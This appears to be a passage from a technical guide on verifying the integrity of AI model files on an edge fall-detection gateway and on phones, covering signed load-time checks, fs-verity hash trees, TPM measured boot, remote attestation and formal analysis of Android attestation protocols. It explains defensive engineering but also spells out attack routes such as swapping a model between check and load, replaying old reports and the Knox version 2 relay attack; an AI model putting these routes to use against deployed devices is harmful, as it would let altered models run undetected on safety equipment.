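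A restart can remove an intruder from the kernel without repairing the model. For example, an intruder might take over the gateway's kernel on Tuesday through a flaw in its network code, edit the model, and patch the loading program in memory so that it skips its check. A power cut on Friday clears the memory, and the gateway restarts with its original kernel and loader, but the edited model is still on the data partition. A load-time check is most useful at this point, because the restored loader can reject the file. The check was useless from Tuesday to Friday because the intruder controlled the program that performs it.

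A vendor that controls the whole device could avoid the problem by putting the model in the chain. On a gateway that uses AVB, the model package could have its own read-only partition, delegated to a separate signing key and protected by its own rollback index. The kernel would then check the weights the same way it checks the system files. The vendor would have to reserve a partition large enough for future models, or two if it wanted to be able to return to the old model after a failed update. An app developer can't do this, because only the manufacturer can change a phone's partitions.

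### Extending the chain to the model

The usual alternative is for a program on a verified partition to check the model at load time, using a reference hash or public key contained in the program. The chain of trust then runs from the burned-in key through the bootloader, VBMeta, the kernel, the system partition and the loading program to the model.

Thistle, a company that sells update software for embedded devices, publishes a short Python version of this pattern for edge AI frameworks such as LiteRT. It has three steps:

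1. The application runs a command-line program, tuc, with the path of the model and the path of its signature file.
2. If tuc returns anything other than success, the application raises an error and stops.
3. Otherwise the application passes the model's path to the framework's normal loading function.

The reference hash also has to be inside the chain, since an attacker who replaces the model could also replace a hash stored beside it. So does everything else that affects the result. Thistle's code finds tuc by searching for its name in the system's list of program folders, and it takes the location of the configuration from an environment variable or, if that isn't set, looks in the current folder. An attacker who can put another program called tuc in an earlier folder on that list can make every model pass. The vendor can prevent this by placing tuc, its configuration and the start-up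 script on the verified partition and referring to them by full path.

Thistle's function also verifies one file at a time, so an application that calls it only for weights.bin leaves labels.txt unprotected.

Storing a reference hash on the system partition would require a new system software release for each new model. A vendor that updates its models often will therefore prefer to store a public key there and use a protected version counter to prevent rollback.

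On a phone, the app that checks the model's hash is usually itself stored on the data partition. After installation, Android's file permissions keep other apps from editing its code or the reference hash inside it. Those permissions don't stop someone who controls the operating system, so the app's check is less secure than the same check in a system program.

Thistle's pattern stops the application when it refuses to load a model, which on the gateway would turn off fall detection. The vendor could instead keep a second, older model on the system partition and have the gateway fall back to it while sending an alert. But anyone able to damage one byte of the current model could then force the gateway to use the older one, so the fallback has to be a model the vendor is still willing to run.

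### One digest or a hash tree

A single digest covers the whole file, so the gateway has to read all 4 GiB before it can compare anything. At 200 MB a second, this takes about 21 seconds at every start. A hash tree lets the gateway check small pieces separately. On Linux, dm-verity does this for a whole read-only partition, and Android uses it for its system partition. fs-verity does it for individual files on a writable partition with a supported file system, such as ext4, f2fs or btrfs.

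To build the tree, the kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so 4096 / 32 = 128 digests fit into one block. The kernel packs the digests into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until a single block remains. The digest of that last block is the root digest. For the gateway's model, the numbers are:

| Level | What the blocks contain | Number of blocks |
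|---|---|---|
| Data | The 4 GiB file | 4,294,967,296 / 4096 = 1,048,576 |
| 1 | Digests of the data blocks | 1,048,576 / 128 = 8192 |
| 2 | Digests of the level 1 blocks | 8192 / 128 = 64 |
| 3 | Digests of the level 2 blocks | 1, half full and padded with zeros |

The tree has 8192 + 64 + 1 = 8257 blocks and takes up about 32 MiB, or 0.8 per cent of the model's size. This agrees with the Linux kernel documentation's *fsverity.rst*, which gives the extra space for large files as about 1/127 of the file's size.

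When the gateway reads one data block with nothing in its cache, the kernel hashes that block and compares the result with the digest in level 1. In the same way, it then checks the level 1 block against level 2, the level 2 block against level 3, and the top block against the root digest. In total it hashes one data block and three tree blocks, or 16 KiB, instead of 4 GiB. An attacker who changed the data block would have to change a digest at every level to match, and the resulting root digest would be wrong.

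Most reads take less work than this because the kernel stops climbing the tree when it reaches a block it has already verified and still has cached. One level 1 block covers 128 data blocks, or 512 KiB of the model, so if the gateway reads the file from start to finish, it needs a new level 1 block only once every 128 reads. Reading in random order is slower.

How much time the tree saves depends on the model. Many neural networks use nearly all their weights for every input, so the gateway would read the whole file while processing its first video frame. It would hash all 1,048,576 data blocks and the tree as well, which is slightly more work than computing a single digest of the file. The kernel's developers had in mind Android app packages, which contain translations and other resources that a given phone may never open. A model package with several languages or many optional adapters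 would benefit similarly.

fs-verity has another advantage at later starts. Once a program has turned it on for a file, the kernel can report the file's digest immediately, whatever the file's size, because it will check the contents against that digest whenever it reads them. Turning it on takes time for a large file, since the kernel has to read the file and build the tree. The kernel refuses to start if any program has the file open for writing, and afterwards nobody can open the file for writing again.

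The digest that fs-verity reports is different from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file. The kernel computes it from a short record containing the root digest, the file's size and the tree's settings. Without the size, a large file could have the same digest as a small one whose only content was the large file's top tree block. An OMS manifest contains the other kind of digest, so the gateway can't compare the two directly. The vendor could sign the fs-verity digest as well. Alternatively, the gateway could install a new model in this order:

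1. Save the file and turn on fs-verity, which freezes its contents.
2. Verify the OMS signature and manifest by reading the frozen file.
3. Record the fs-verity digest where an attacker can't change it.

Verifying the manifest before freezing the file would leave time for someone to edit the file in between.

By itself, fs-verity detects only accidental damage. An attacker who can write to the folder can delete or rename the protected file and replace it with another that has fs-verity turned on and its own valid hash tree. The replacement will have a different digest, but this reveals the swap only if something compares the digest with a trusted one. The loader must also reject files without fs-verity. Copies of a protected file, including those restored from a backup, do not keep the protection.

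The kernel can verify a signature on a file's fs-verity digest when a program opens the file, but its developers advise great care with this feature. Signature verification doesn't force any file to have fs-verity, and it accepts the same keys for every file on the device. A vendor can address the first limitation with a policy in the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture that requires valid signatures on chosen files. The kernel enforces this policy whichever program opens the model, so an attacker can't avoid it by editing the application.

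### Changes after the check

Thistle promises in its documentation that "your device never loads a tampered or unauthorized model", but the published code has a time-of-check gap. The application gives the model's path to tuc, which opens the file, verifies it and closes it. The application then gives the same path to the loading function, which opens the file at that path. An attacker who can write to the folder can rename another file into place between the two steps, and can try again at each restart if the swap is mistimed.

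Opening the file once and using that open file for both hashing and loading would defeat the renaming trick, but not an attacker who edits the file in place. A safer method is to read the whole model into the application's own memory, hash that copy, and load the model from it, so that the framework receives the same bytes that passed the check. The gateway needs 4 GiB of free memory for this, possibly more if the framework makes a second copy, and the framework must be able to load a model from memory instead of a path.

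Many programs avoid the copy by memory-mapping the file. The file then appears to the program as part of its memory, but the kernel reads each page from storage only when the program first uses it. If memory runs short, the kernel may discard a page and read it again later. A hash computed at the start doesn't cover these later reads. Other programs' edits to the file can also show up in the mapped memory. The time-of-check gap then lasts as long as the model is running, which on the gateway could be months.

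fs-verity closes this part of the gap. Nobody can edit the file in the ordinary way, and the kernel verifies a page every time it reads it from storage. If an intruder goes around the file system and writes directly to the storage device, the next read of that block from storage fails. This also works against a storage card with malicious firmware, which could supply the genuine model while the loader computes a hash and an altered one afterwards.

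When a read from a mapped file fails, the kernel sends the program a SIGBUS signal instead of an ordinary error message, and the signal normally ends the program. If the altered block contains weights that the model uses only for some inputs, the gateway could run for hours before crashing. The vendor needs another program to detect the crash, report it and keep the gateway from restarting endlessly.

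A dm-verity setting can bring the gap back by making the kernel verify each data block only the first time it reads it. Manufacturers can use this setting to save processing time on small devices. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns that it detects changes made while the device was off, but not those made while it is running. The setting would remove much of the benefit of checking by block for a gateway that discards and rereads parts of a large model.

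Even in their strongest configuration, both features check data only as it is read from storage into memory. While a verified page remains in the kernel's cache, the kernel supplies it without checking it again. An attacker who controls the kernel or can cause bit flips in the memory chips can change the cached page or the application's own memory. Checks against the hash tree would not detect this unless the kernel discarded the page and read it again.

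### Weights converted for an accelerator

Block checks also don't cover weights that the runtime has converted for an accelerator. If the runtime saves the converted copy, it may load that copy at the next start without reading the verified original.

The vendor could convert the model and sign the result. This is practical for a gateway with one known accelerator, but much harder for an app that runs on hundreds of phone models. The gateway could instead discard the saved copy and convert the verified original again at every start, which slows startup but needs no extra keys. Or it could sign the converted copy on the device.

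Android already does this for some of its own compiled code, though not for models. Updating the Android Runtime, which runs apps, can require the phone to recompile certain system files and save the results on the data partition. The Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture* describes how a program called odsign protects these compiled files. Early in each boot, odsign makes sure the files are current, has the phone generate any that are missing, and records the fs-verity digests of new files in a signed list. At later boots, it verifies the list's signature and compares the digests. If something doesn't match, the phone deletes all the compiled files and tries to regenerate them.

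The signing key has to be on the phone, so an intruder might try to use it to sign a false list. Android prevents this by making odsign's key usable only at boot level 30, an early stage of start-up when all running code comes from verified partitions. By the time an intruder's program can run, the phone has moved to a higher level and the key no longer works.

On phones with an older version of the key-protection software, Keymaster 4.0, this depends on a sequence of keys, each derived from the one before:

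K(i+1) = HKDF(K(i), fixed string)

HKDF is a function that derives a new key from an old one and can't feasibly be reversed. The phone encrypts odsign's signing key with K(30). When it moves to the next level, it derives the next key and erases K(30), which it then can't recover. An intruder who had compromised both the file system and Android's access controls could still get around this by creating a new starting key. Version 4.1 prevented this by allowing the phone to create starting keys only during early start-up.

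A gateway vendor could protect converted weights in the same way, but odsign finishes before any untrusted program runs, whereas a gateway may download a model after startup. The gateway would have to either wait for the next restart to convert the model and sign the result, or allow a program that runs later to use the signing key. The conversion program also has to be on a verified partition, because the signature would show only that the copy hasn't changed since the conversion.

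Thistle also describes a way to protect weights in memory. A program inside Arm's TrustZone decrypts the model, and a kernel module lets only approved applications read the decrypted weights. Thistle notes that a privileged attacker can bypass this unless the vendor also uses secure boot, dm-verity and several restrictions on the kernel. The design is mainly for secrecy. It encrypts the model with AES in counter mode, which doesn't detect changes on its own. Flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, so an attacker who can't read the model could still damage it. To detect this, the TrustZone program would also need to verify a signature before releasing the weights.

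## Remote attestation with TPMs and phone security hardware

Remote attestation lets the monitoring service check whether the gateway that sent an alert is still running the approved software. The gateway reports only what it has measured, and on most devices that doesn't include the model unless somebody adds it.

### Measured boot and the extend rule

In measured boot, each start-up stage computes the digest of the next stage, writes that digest to an event log and sends it to the TPM before handing over control. An altered kernel will still start, but the previous stage will already have recorded its digest.

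The TPM doesn't inspect any software itself. As Birkholz and colleagues note, another component has to feed it the measurements. The TPM keeps them in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. The registers used during start-up return to zero when the gateway restarts, and until then software can change them only by extending them:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. Suppose the gateway measures its bootloader, kernel and model into one register, and their digests are d1, d2 and d3. The register then takes these values in turn:

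```
P1 = H(0  || d1)
P2 = H(P1 || d2)
P3 = H(P2 || d3)
```

P3 is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on all three digests and on their order.

The event log is an ordinary file, so an intruder can edit it. To escape detection, the false log must still produce P3 when replayed, so its last step must satisfy H(x || d) = P3 for some x and d. If the pair (x, d) differs from (P2, d3), the intruder has found a collision in H. If the pairs are the same, the last entry is genuine, and the same reasoning applies to the entry before it. A log with entries added or removed would need some input that hashes to the all-zero starting value. Changing, reordering or deleting entries without detection therefore requires breaking the hash function.

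The intruder can't change the register from a bad value B to the expected value P3 either, because that would require a digest d with H(B || d) = P3, which nobody can feasibly find. Restarting the gateway clears the register, but the start-up code then repeats the measurements before the intruder's code can run.

The TPM protects only measurements that the gateway made before an intrusion. An intruder who takes over the kernel can't erase those measurements, but can load an altered model and send the TPM the digest of the genuine one.

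The first measurement comes from the root of trust. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, warn that if this measurement is unreliable, so is the whole chain. Their guide, written for equipment such as routers, assigns the registers as follows:

| PCR | Measurements |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Initial firmware and its configuration |
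| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices and their configuration |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader and its configuration |
| 6 | Items chosen by the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure boot keys and settings |
| 8 and 9 | Items measured by the bootloader |
| 10 | Items measured by the running operating system |

Separate registers let a vendor update one kind of software without changing the expected values for the others.

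### One attestation of the gateway

Before the first attestation, the gateway's vendor gives the verifier a signed list of reference values, which are the digests of approved software. An attestation then has seven steps:

1. The verifier sends the gateway a fresh random number, called a nonce, and a list of PCRs.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a digest of those PCR values. The result is called a quote.
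3. The gateway returns the quote, the event log and the certificate for the signing key.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate leads to a manufacturer it trusts and that the signature is valid.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the answer arrived in time.
6. It replays the log by applying the extend rule to each entry, and checks that the results match the quote.
7. It compares the entries with the reference values and gives the monitoring service a result.

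The log needs no signature of its own because replaying it exposes any change. The nonce stops an intruder from resending a quote that the gateway made before the intrusion. The nonce can't show that nothing has changed since the TPM signed. Birkholz and colleagues treat this race condition as unavoidable, so a verifier can only set a maximum age for reports.

The certificate has to identify this particular gateway, or an intruder could forward a genuine quote from another one. Fedorkow and colleagues require the TPM to hold an identity key for the network connection and an attestation key for quotes, and the certificates for both keys must give the same serial number. The attestation key can sign only quotes. If the gateway used its general-purpose identity key for quotes, an intruder could ask the TPM to sign a made-up one.

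A compromised gateway can also withhold its response, so the service has to treat a missing response as a failure. Physical theft of a TPM is harder to detect. Fedorkow and colleagues note that if someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, the verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original.

Some gateways have no TPM chip. SecurityInfoWatch describes a partnership between ZEDEDA, which sells an edge computing platform, and SecEdge, which makes a firmware TPM for Arm devices. The companies say the firmware TPM runs inside the main processor, works on existing hardware and can receive updates. The product offers device attestation, secure boot and encrypted storage, but protection for AI models is only planned.

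### Adding the model to the log

The start-up measurements usually end with the kernel and its configuration. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue the log by measuring files when programs open them. For each file it hashes the contents, adds the digest and the file's path to the log, and extends PCR 10 with a digest of that entry. With the invented digests from the gateway's manifest, a simplified log might contain:

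```
10   3f9a61c2...   /models/config.json
10   b07e44d9...   /models/labels.txt
10   91c5e8a0...   /models/weights.bin
```

The vendor has to configure IMA to measure these files. IMA's built-in policy covers programs, plus any files that the root account opens for reading, so it would miss a model opened by a program running under an ordinary account. A custom rule can select every file that the loader's account reads. The gateway should load this rule from a verified partition before the loader starts, or an intruder could remove it.

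The verifier then sees the following:

| What happens on the gateway | Event log | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| It loads the approved version 8 | Known digest | Pass |
| Someone edits the weights, and the gateway loads them | Unknown digest | Fail |
| It loads version 9 before the verifier has the new reference values | Unknown digest | Fail |
| Someone reinstalls version 7 | Old but known digest | Pass, unless the vendor has withdrawn version 7 |
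| A program opens the model for writing while another is reading it | Violation entry | Depends on the verifier's policy |
| An intruder in the kernel changes the weights in memory | No new entry | Pass |

The verifier cannot distinguish a legitimate update from a tampered model until it receives the new reference values. If the gateway updates without restarting, the log contains both the old and new digests, since nobody can remove the earlier entry. The log lists the files that programs have opened since start-up, which may differ from what is in memory now.

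IMA normally has to read all 4 GiB of the weights to compute their digest. Recent kernels let it record the fs-verity digest instead, which avoids the full read and narrows the gap between checking the weights and using them. The vendor must then publish the fs-verity digest as the reference value.

The loader could also make the measurement itself, by hashing the copy of the model in its own memory and extending a spare PCR with the digest before running that copy. A separate register simplifies verification. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that a verifier needs every log entry for a register before it can trust any of them, and PCR 10 may have thousands. But the vendor must prevent other programs from extending the spare register, or one of them could add the genuine model's digest while the gateway runs something else.

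Fedorkow and colleagues include IMA in their design but leave continuous checking of memory to other researchers. An ordinary TPM quote therefore can't reveal the intruder described in the last row of the table.

### What phones report

Phones have no TPM that apps can use for remote attestation. Instead, Android and iOS offer attestation services based on the phone's own security hardware.

With Android key attestation, an app asks the phone to create a key pair in its TEE or in a separate security chip. The phone returns a certificate that describes the key and the phone and chains to a Google root certificate. The app's server can check the certificate without contacting Google for each request, although it needs Google's list of revoked certificates.

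Google's Play Integrity service evaluates the phone and the app, and the app forwards the verdict to its own server. In the IETF architecture, this is the passport model, in which the device obtains a result from a verifier and presents it to the service that needs it. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the service, which passes it to the verifier.

With App Attest, an iPhone app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine instance of the app. The app signs later requests with that key, and its server can check the signatures without contacting Apple.

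The main fields are:

| Service | About the phone | About the app | Supplied by the app or its server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Lock state, boot state, boot key, digest of the VBMeta data, system version and security patch dates | Package name, version and digest of the signing certificate | Challenge |
| Play Integrity | Graded verdicts on whether the phone is genuine and intact | Package name, version, digest of the signing certificate, and whether Google Play recognises the app | Nonce or request hash |
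| App Attest | No separate boot-state field | Developer's team identifier and the app's identifier | Hash of the request, with a counter to detect replays |

None of these services has a field for an AI model, but some fields can identify one indirectly. If a manufacturer puts a model on Android's system partition, the VBMeta digest covers it, and a verifier that knows the system release can work out which model that release contains. The app's version and signing certificate can identify a model inside the app package, if the phone checked the package properly at installation. Neither method works for a model that the app downloads later, because replacing the file changes none of the fields.

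The fields in an Android certificate also come from different sources. The bootloader supplies the boot state to the security hardware, so an intruder who takes over Android later can't change it. Android supplies the package name and signing certificate. A compromised kernel could therefore obtain a certificate with the correct boot state and a false app name.

If an owner installs another operating system and relocks the bootloader, Google's key attestation reports the phone as locked and identifies the owner's boot key, so a server can choose to accept systems signed with that key. But Google's Play Integrity normally withholds its stronger device verdicts from such phones.

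### Sending a model hash from the app

An app can add the missing information by hashing the model itself. Its server sends a nonce, and the app computes:

request hash = H(nonce || model digest || request data)

On Android, the app can submit this value to Play Integrity as the request hash or sign it with a key that the phone has already attested. On iOS, the app signs the value with its App Attest key. The app sends the model digest along with the result so the server can recompute the value and check the digest against its list of approved models.

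Changing the digest on its way to the server invalidates the result. If an attacker repackages the Android app with a different model, the signing certificate changes, and a server that checks the certificate will reject the request. On a phone with an unlocked bootloader, key attestation reveals the boot state.

The security hardware signs whatever value the app provides, without checking the model itself. An intruder who takes over the kernel after a phone has booted properly can patch the app in memory so that it loads an altered model but sends the approved model's digest. Every field in the attestation will still be correct. A careless developer can cause the same mismatch by hashing one file and loading another.

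The model hash is only as trustworthy as the app that computes it. A TEE program that reads the model directly would reduce this dependence, which is AttestLLM's aim, but ordinary app developers usually can't install their own programs in a phone's TEE.

### Layered identity and attestation tokens

Many small devices have neither a TPM nor a phone's security hardware. The Trusted Computing Group, which also publishes the TPM specifications, designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for such devices. A DICE device contains a secret, S(0), that only its first start-up code can read. At each stage, the device derives a new secret from the old one and the digest of the next program:

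S(i+1) = F(S(i), H(program i+1))

F is a one-way function. Each program must erase its own secret before starting the next, much as Android erases old keys in odsign's key sequence. Each program also creates a key pair from the next program's secret and signs a certificate containing the next program's digest. A verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the last program, which signs the verifier's nonce.

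If someone alters a program, its secret and keys change, and so do those of every later program. The altered program therefore can't sign with the old key. But an intruder who takes over the last program while it is running can copy its key and use it elsewhere. With a TPM, such an intruder can use the attestation key but can't copy it.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF specification, defines a format for a device's report, which is a message made up of claims about the device or its software. The recipient may trust the device fully, partly or not at all. For example, the monitoring service could display alerts from a gateway with an outdated kernel but have someone confirm them by phone before calling an ambulance.

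Manufacturers choose claims for their own products. Espressif's *Attestation* describes a service on the company's microcontrollers that issues attestation tokens. Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), a security framework for small devices, has its own version of the token. According to PSA Certified, the framework's certification scheme, a token can show details including the device's identity, its installed software and that software's integrity, its certification status and its hardware maker. In a memo on the PSA token, Tschofenig calls it a vendor extension and not a standard.

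### A second token for the model

In *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, Baciu, Braeken and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a token for the model. They built a TinyML (machine learning on microcontrollers) prototype on an STM32H573 chip with 2 MB of flash storage.

The prototype's device token is an ordinary PSA token, signed with a key from the chip's manufacturer. It contains digests of the bootloader, the security software and the application. The model token gives the model's name, version, publisher and hash, and can also include its training dataset, accuracy and architecture. The device manufacturer or another party supplies the key that signs the model token. The model token includes a hash of the device token, so an attacker can't combine a good device token from one chip with a model token from another.

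The two tokens total 1084 bytes, and the device generates them in 27.8 ms if the model token leaves out the architecture. The anomaly detection models that Baciu and colleagues had in mind take 15 to 20 ms to process one input, so an occasional attestation would cause little delay. But the 27.8 ms figure assumes the manufacturer computed the model's hash in advance and stored it on the device. A token with a stored hash can't reveal later changes to the model. Attestation with a fresh hash and a full description of the architecture took up to six times as long as processing one input.

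Baciu and colleagues define the fresh hash as H(w || nonce), where w is the model. With this order, a dishonest application could compute valid hashes after deleting the model. SHA-256 processes its input from beginning to end and keeps only a short internal state, so the application could process the genuine model once, save that state, and finish the calculation for any new nonce. H(nonce || w) would be safer because the application would have to read the whole model again for each nonce. Even then, an application with enough storage could keep a genuine copy for attestation and run an altered one.

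In the prototype, the application that runs the model also answers attestation requests, and it runs outside the chip's protected area. The service therefore has to use the device token to check the application before it relies on the model token. The developers compiled the model into the application's firmware image, so any change to the model also changes the application digest in the device token. The model token is more useful when the model is in a separate file, or when the device continues training it after start-up.

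The design needs an unchangeable root of trust and TrustZone, which many cheap microcontrollers lack. The model token can also become large. A description of MobileNetV1, a small image model, takes about 55 kB. Baciu and colleagues found no standard claims for describing models, so two manufacturers could describe the same model differently.

Signed tokens do suit devices with little computing power in another way, because they don't need an encrypted connection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, too demanding for TinyML devices. A token's signature lets the recipient detect changes to its contents even without TLS, but anyone on the network can read any claims the device doesn't encrypt.

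### Evidence of how a model was made

Attestation can also cover how a model was produced. Property attestation shows that a model or dataset has some property, such as having come from a particular training run. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to large generative models. It runs an operation inside a protected virtual machine, measures the inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign the measurements.

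PAL\*M covers quantization, so it could help with the problem Liu and Tsai identified, that an outsider can't recreate a quantized file from the published weights. Instead of repeating the conversion, the gateway's vendor could check signed evidence that a measured program produced that particular file from those weights.

Training datasets may be too large for protected memory, and training programs read the records in random order. A normal hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M uses a hash that combines the records' digests so that the same records give the same result in any order.

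Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations. They tested the system on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator, so a vendor could use it before shipping a model, but not on a phone or a small gateway. They exclude physical attacks and treat side channels, such as timing leaks, as a separate problem.

### Releasing a key only after attestation

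A vendor that sends out its model in encrypted form can make attestation a condition for releasing the decryption key.

A TPM can do a simple integrity check offline. The vendor or gateway seals the model's decryption key to certain PCR values, and the TPM releases the key only while the registers hold those values. If someone starts the gateway with an altered kernel, the values differ and the model stays encrypted. A genuine kernel update also changes the values, so the update program must reseal the key beforehand or the gateway will lose access to the model.

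OPAQUE, a company that sells isolated computing environments, released a remote version called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. The manifest identifies the encrypted weights and lists the software measurements that may receive the key. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key service, both sign it. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the release takes place in four steps:

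1. The program that will run the model asks the key service for a single-use challenge.
2. The hardware signs the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key that belongs to this launch.
3. The key service checks the signatures, certificates, revocation status and age of the evidence, and compares the measurement with the manifest.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the model key with the temporary public key.

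The temporary key protects against an attacker who forwards evidence from an approved machine, because only the program on that machine can decrypt the answer.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, describes a test in which the key service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a modified program. Siddique points out that the test used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, with no protected hardware or model weights. The software also passed all 91 of its published tests, but these use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on real AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

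Siddique also warns that an approved measurement doesn't make a program safe. If the approved program can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation. According to Help Net Security, the key service also can't distinguish a signature made by genuine hardware from one an attacker makes with a key extracted from that hardware.

WCM mainly protects the model's secrecy. An attacker who wants the shop gateway to run a different model doesn't need the key to the original. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) suggests releasing both keys and credentials only to approved software. If the monitoring service requires such a credential, it will reject alerts from a gateway that an attacker has restarted with unapproved software and a substitute model. It will still accept alerts from an attacker who takes over the approved software after that software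 has received the credential.

Microsoft recommends checking the device through attestation and the model through provenance records, because an approved device can load a poisoned model and a genuine model can run on a compromised device. It also recommends treating each release as a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence. WCM works similarly, and if a renewal fails, the program must stop serving the model and erase its key. Siddique cautions that a status change in the Python software doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

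For devices that are often offline, leases have the same trade-off as the expiry dates on update files. With a six-hour lease, a stolen gateway could keep using the model for up to six hours after the vendor revoked its access, but a seven-hour network failure would turn off fall detection in the shop. A longer lease would keep fall detection running through longer failures but let a stolen gateway use the model for longer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay patches and oversight. Microsoft says disconnected devices must verify and enforce the rules locally, and should postpone risky operations if the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. It also recommends physical controls for attacks that measurements can't detect.

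### Keeping reference values up to date

Reference values need to be maintained for as long as the devices are in use. For early start-up, the firmware supplier can often publish one expected value for each PCR, because the same programs run in the same order every time. PCR 10 is less predictable because its value depends on the order in which files open. Four model files can open in 24 different orders, each producing a different final value, so the verifier has to replay the log and check each entry separately.

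Checking entries separately also keeps the lists short. If a vendor supports three firmware versions, four kernels and five models, the verifier needs 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 reference digests. If the gateway measured its firmware, kernel and model into one register and the verifier compared only the final value, the verifier would need 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 digests, even with a fixed measurement order.

The vendor should send the verifier the digests for a new model before any gateway installs it, or the whole fleet will appear compromised. If this happens often, monitoring staff may start to ignore failures. The vendor should withdraw the old digests once most gateways have updated, while allowing for those that were offline. If it never withdraws them, a gateway that has been rolled back to an old model will still pass attestation.

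Fedorkow and colleagues expect the software's supplier to sign the reference values, but an administrator may also make approved changes on site, such as adding a key. The verifier needs a policy for conflicts between these sources. Common formats would make lists from several suppliers easier to combine. One draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* from October 2024 describes such a format for reference values and for manufacturers' statements about their hardware.

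### What attestation reveals about users

An attestation report can reveal a lot about a device and its owner. Birkholz and colleagues warn that reported software versions help attackers choose targets, and that reports about applications such as a blood pressure monitor can reveal personal details. An IMA log can be especially revealing because it contains file names, so the shop gateway's log might show the monitoring service what other software the shopkeeper uses.

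Certificates can also make a device traceable. Fedorkow and colleagues put the serial number in each certificate and limit their design to equipment that doesn't need to hide its identity. This is reasonable for a router or a shop gateway. On a phone, such a certificate would let unrelated apps recognise the same owner.

Android originally reduced this risk by having large batches of phones share an attestation key, with a suggested batch size of 100,000. A server could then tell which batch a phone belonged to, but not which phone it was. However, if a shared key leaks, Google may have to revoke the certificates of every phone in the batch. Newer phones avoid this by regularly getting short-lived certificates from Google.

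Birkholz and colleagues mention another approach, Direct Anonymous Attestation, which uses cryptography to show that a device belongs to a large group without identifying the device. Services can also request less information. The monitoring service needs only the pass or fail result for the gateway and its model, which a separate verifier could send without forwarding the log.

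## What can be proved about attestation, and under which assumptions

A formal proof about an attestation protocol shows that no attacker of a stated kind can make a verifier accept a false report. The proof's value to the monitoring service depends on which attackers it does not cover.

### Searching for attacks by machine

Symbolic protocol verification treats messages as formulas instead of strings of bits. A signed report is the term sign(report, key), and someone without the key can copy this term or pass it on but can't make a new one. The analyst therefore assumes perfect cryptography, so nobody can guess a key, forge a signature or find a collision. But the attacker controls the network and can read, drop, delay, reorder or rewrite any message. Researchers call this the Dolev-Yao model, after the computer scientists who described it in 1983.

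The analyst writes down each party's steps in the protocol and a property that should always hold. A program then searches for a run that violates the property. It may find one, which is an attack, or show that none exists for any number of devices and sessions. It may also never finish, because no algorithm can settle every case.

For example, if the monitoring service didn't require a fresh nonce, the program would find a run in which an intruder resends a report that the gateway made before the intrusion.

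### Four Android protocols

In *Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* (2023), Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues at the University of Birmingham used a tool of this kind, the Tamarin prover, to model Samsung's Knox attestation (versions 2 and 3), Google's SafetyNet and Android Key Attestation. They modelled SafetyNet twice because its older form relied on checks inside Android and its later form relied on hardware. Google has since replaced SafetyNet with Play Integrity, and a proof about the old service doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

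The attacker in these models controls the network and owns phones. They can repackage apps, install their own apps on an intact phone and unlock the bootloader of another. On the unlocked phone, they can forge the nonce and the app's identity in a report, but the hardware still marks the phone as tampered. On the intact phone, the attacker's apps can request reports, but only under the apps' true identities.

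Aldoseri and colleagues tested four properties:

- Integrity: if the server accepts a report as valid, an honest developer published the app and the phone was intact when it made the report.
- Secrecy: the attacker never gets hold of a report that the server later accepts as valid.
- Uniqueness: the server accepts each report only once.
- Recentness: the server asked for the report before the phone made it.

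| Protocol | Integrity | Secrecy | Uniqueness | Recentness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet, software checks | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| SafetyNet, hardware checks | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Knox version 2 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Knox version 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Key Attestation, as Google recommended using it | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Other researchers had already broken the software version of SafetyNet, and the team included it to confirm that their models could detect a known flaw. The attack on Knox version 2 was new. Its reports described the phone but not the app, so an attacker could proceed as follows:

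1. A tampered phone asks the developer's server for a nonce.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to an app of their own on an intact Samsung phone.
3. The intact phone's hardware signs a report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker sends that report to the server from the tampered phone.

Samsung confirmed the problem in theory and asked for a working demonstration. The researchers couldn't build one because Samsung provides the necessary software only to partners who sign a confidentiality agreement. Version 3 adds the app's identity to the report, and Samsung told the researchers that phones with Android 13 accept only this version.

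Key Attestation failed because the code Google recommended to developers didn't set a challenge, so the only sign of a report's age was a time from Android's clock. An attacker could set the clock forward, obtain a report while the phone was intact, and use it after compromising the phone. When the team added a nonce to the model, recentness held. Google accepted the finding and promised to correct its documentation.

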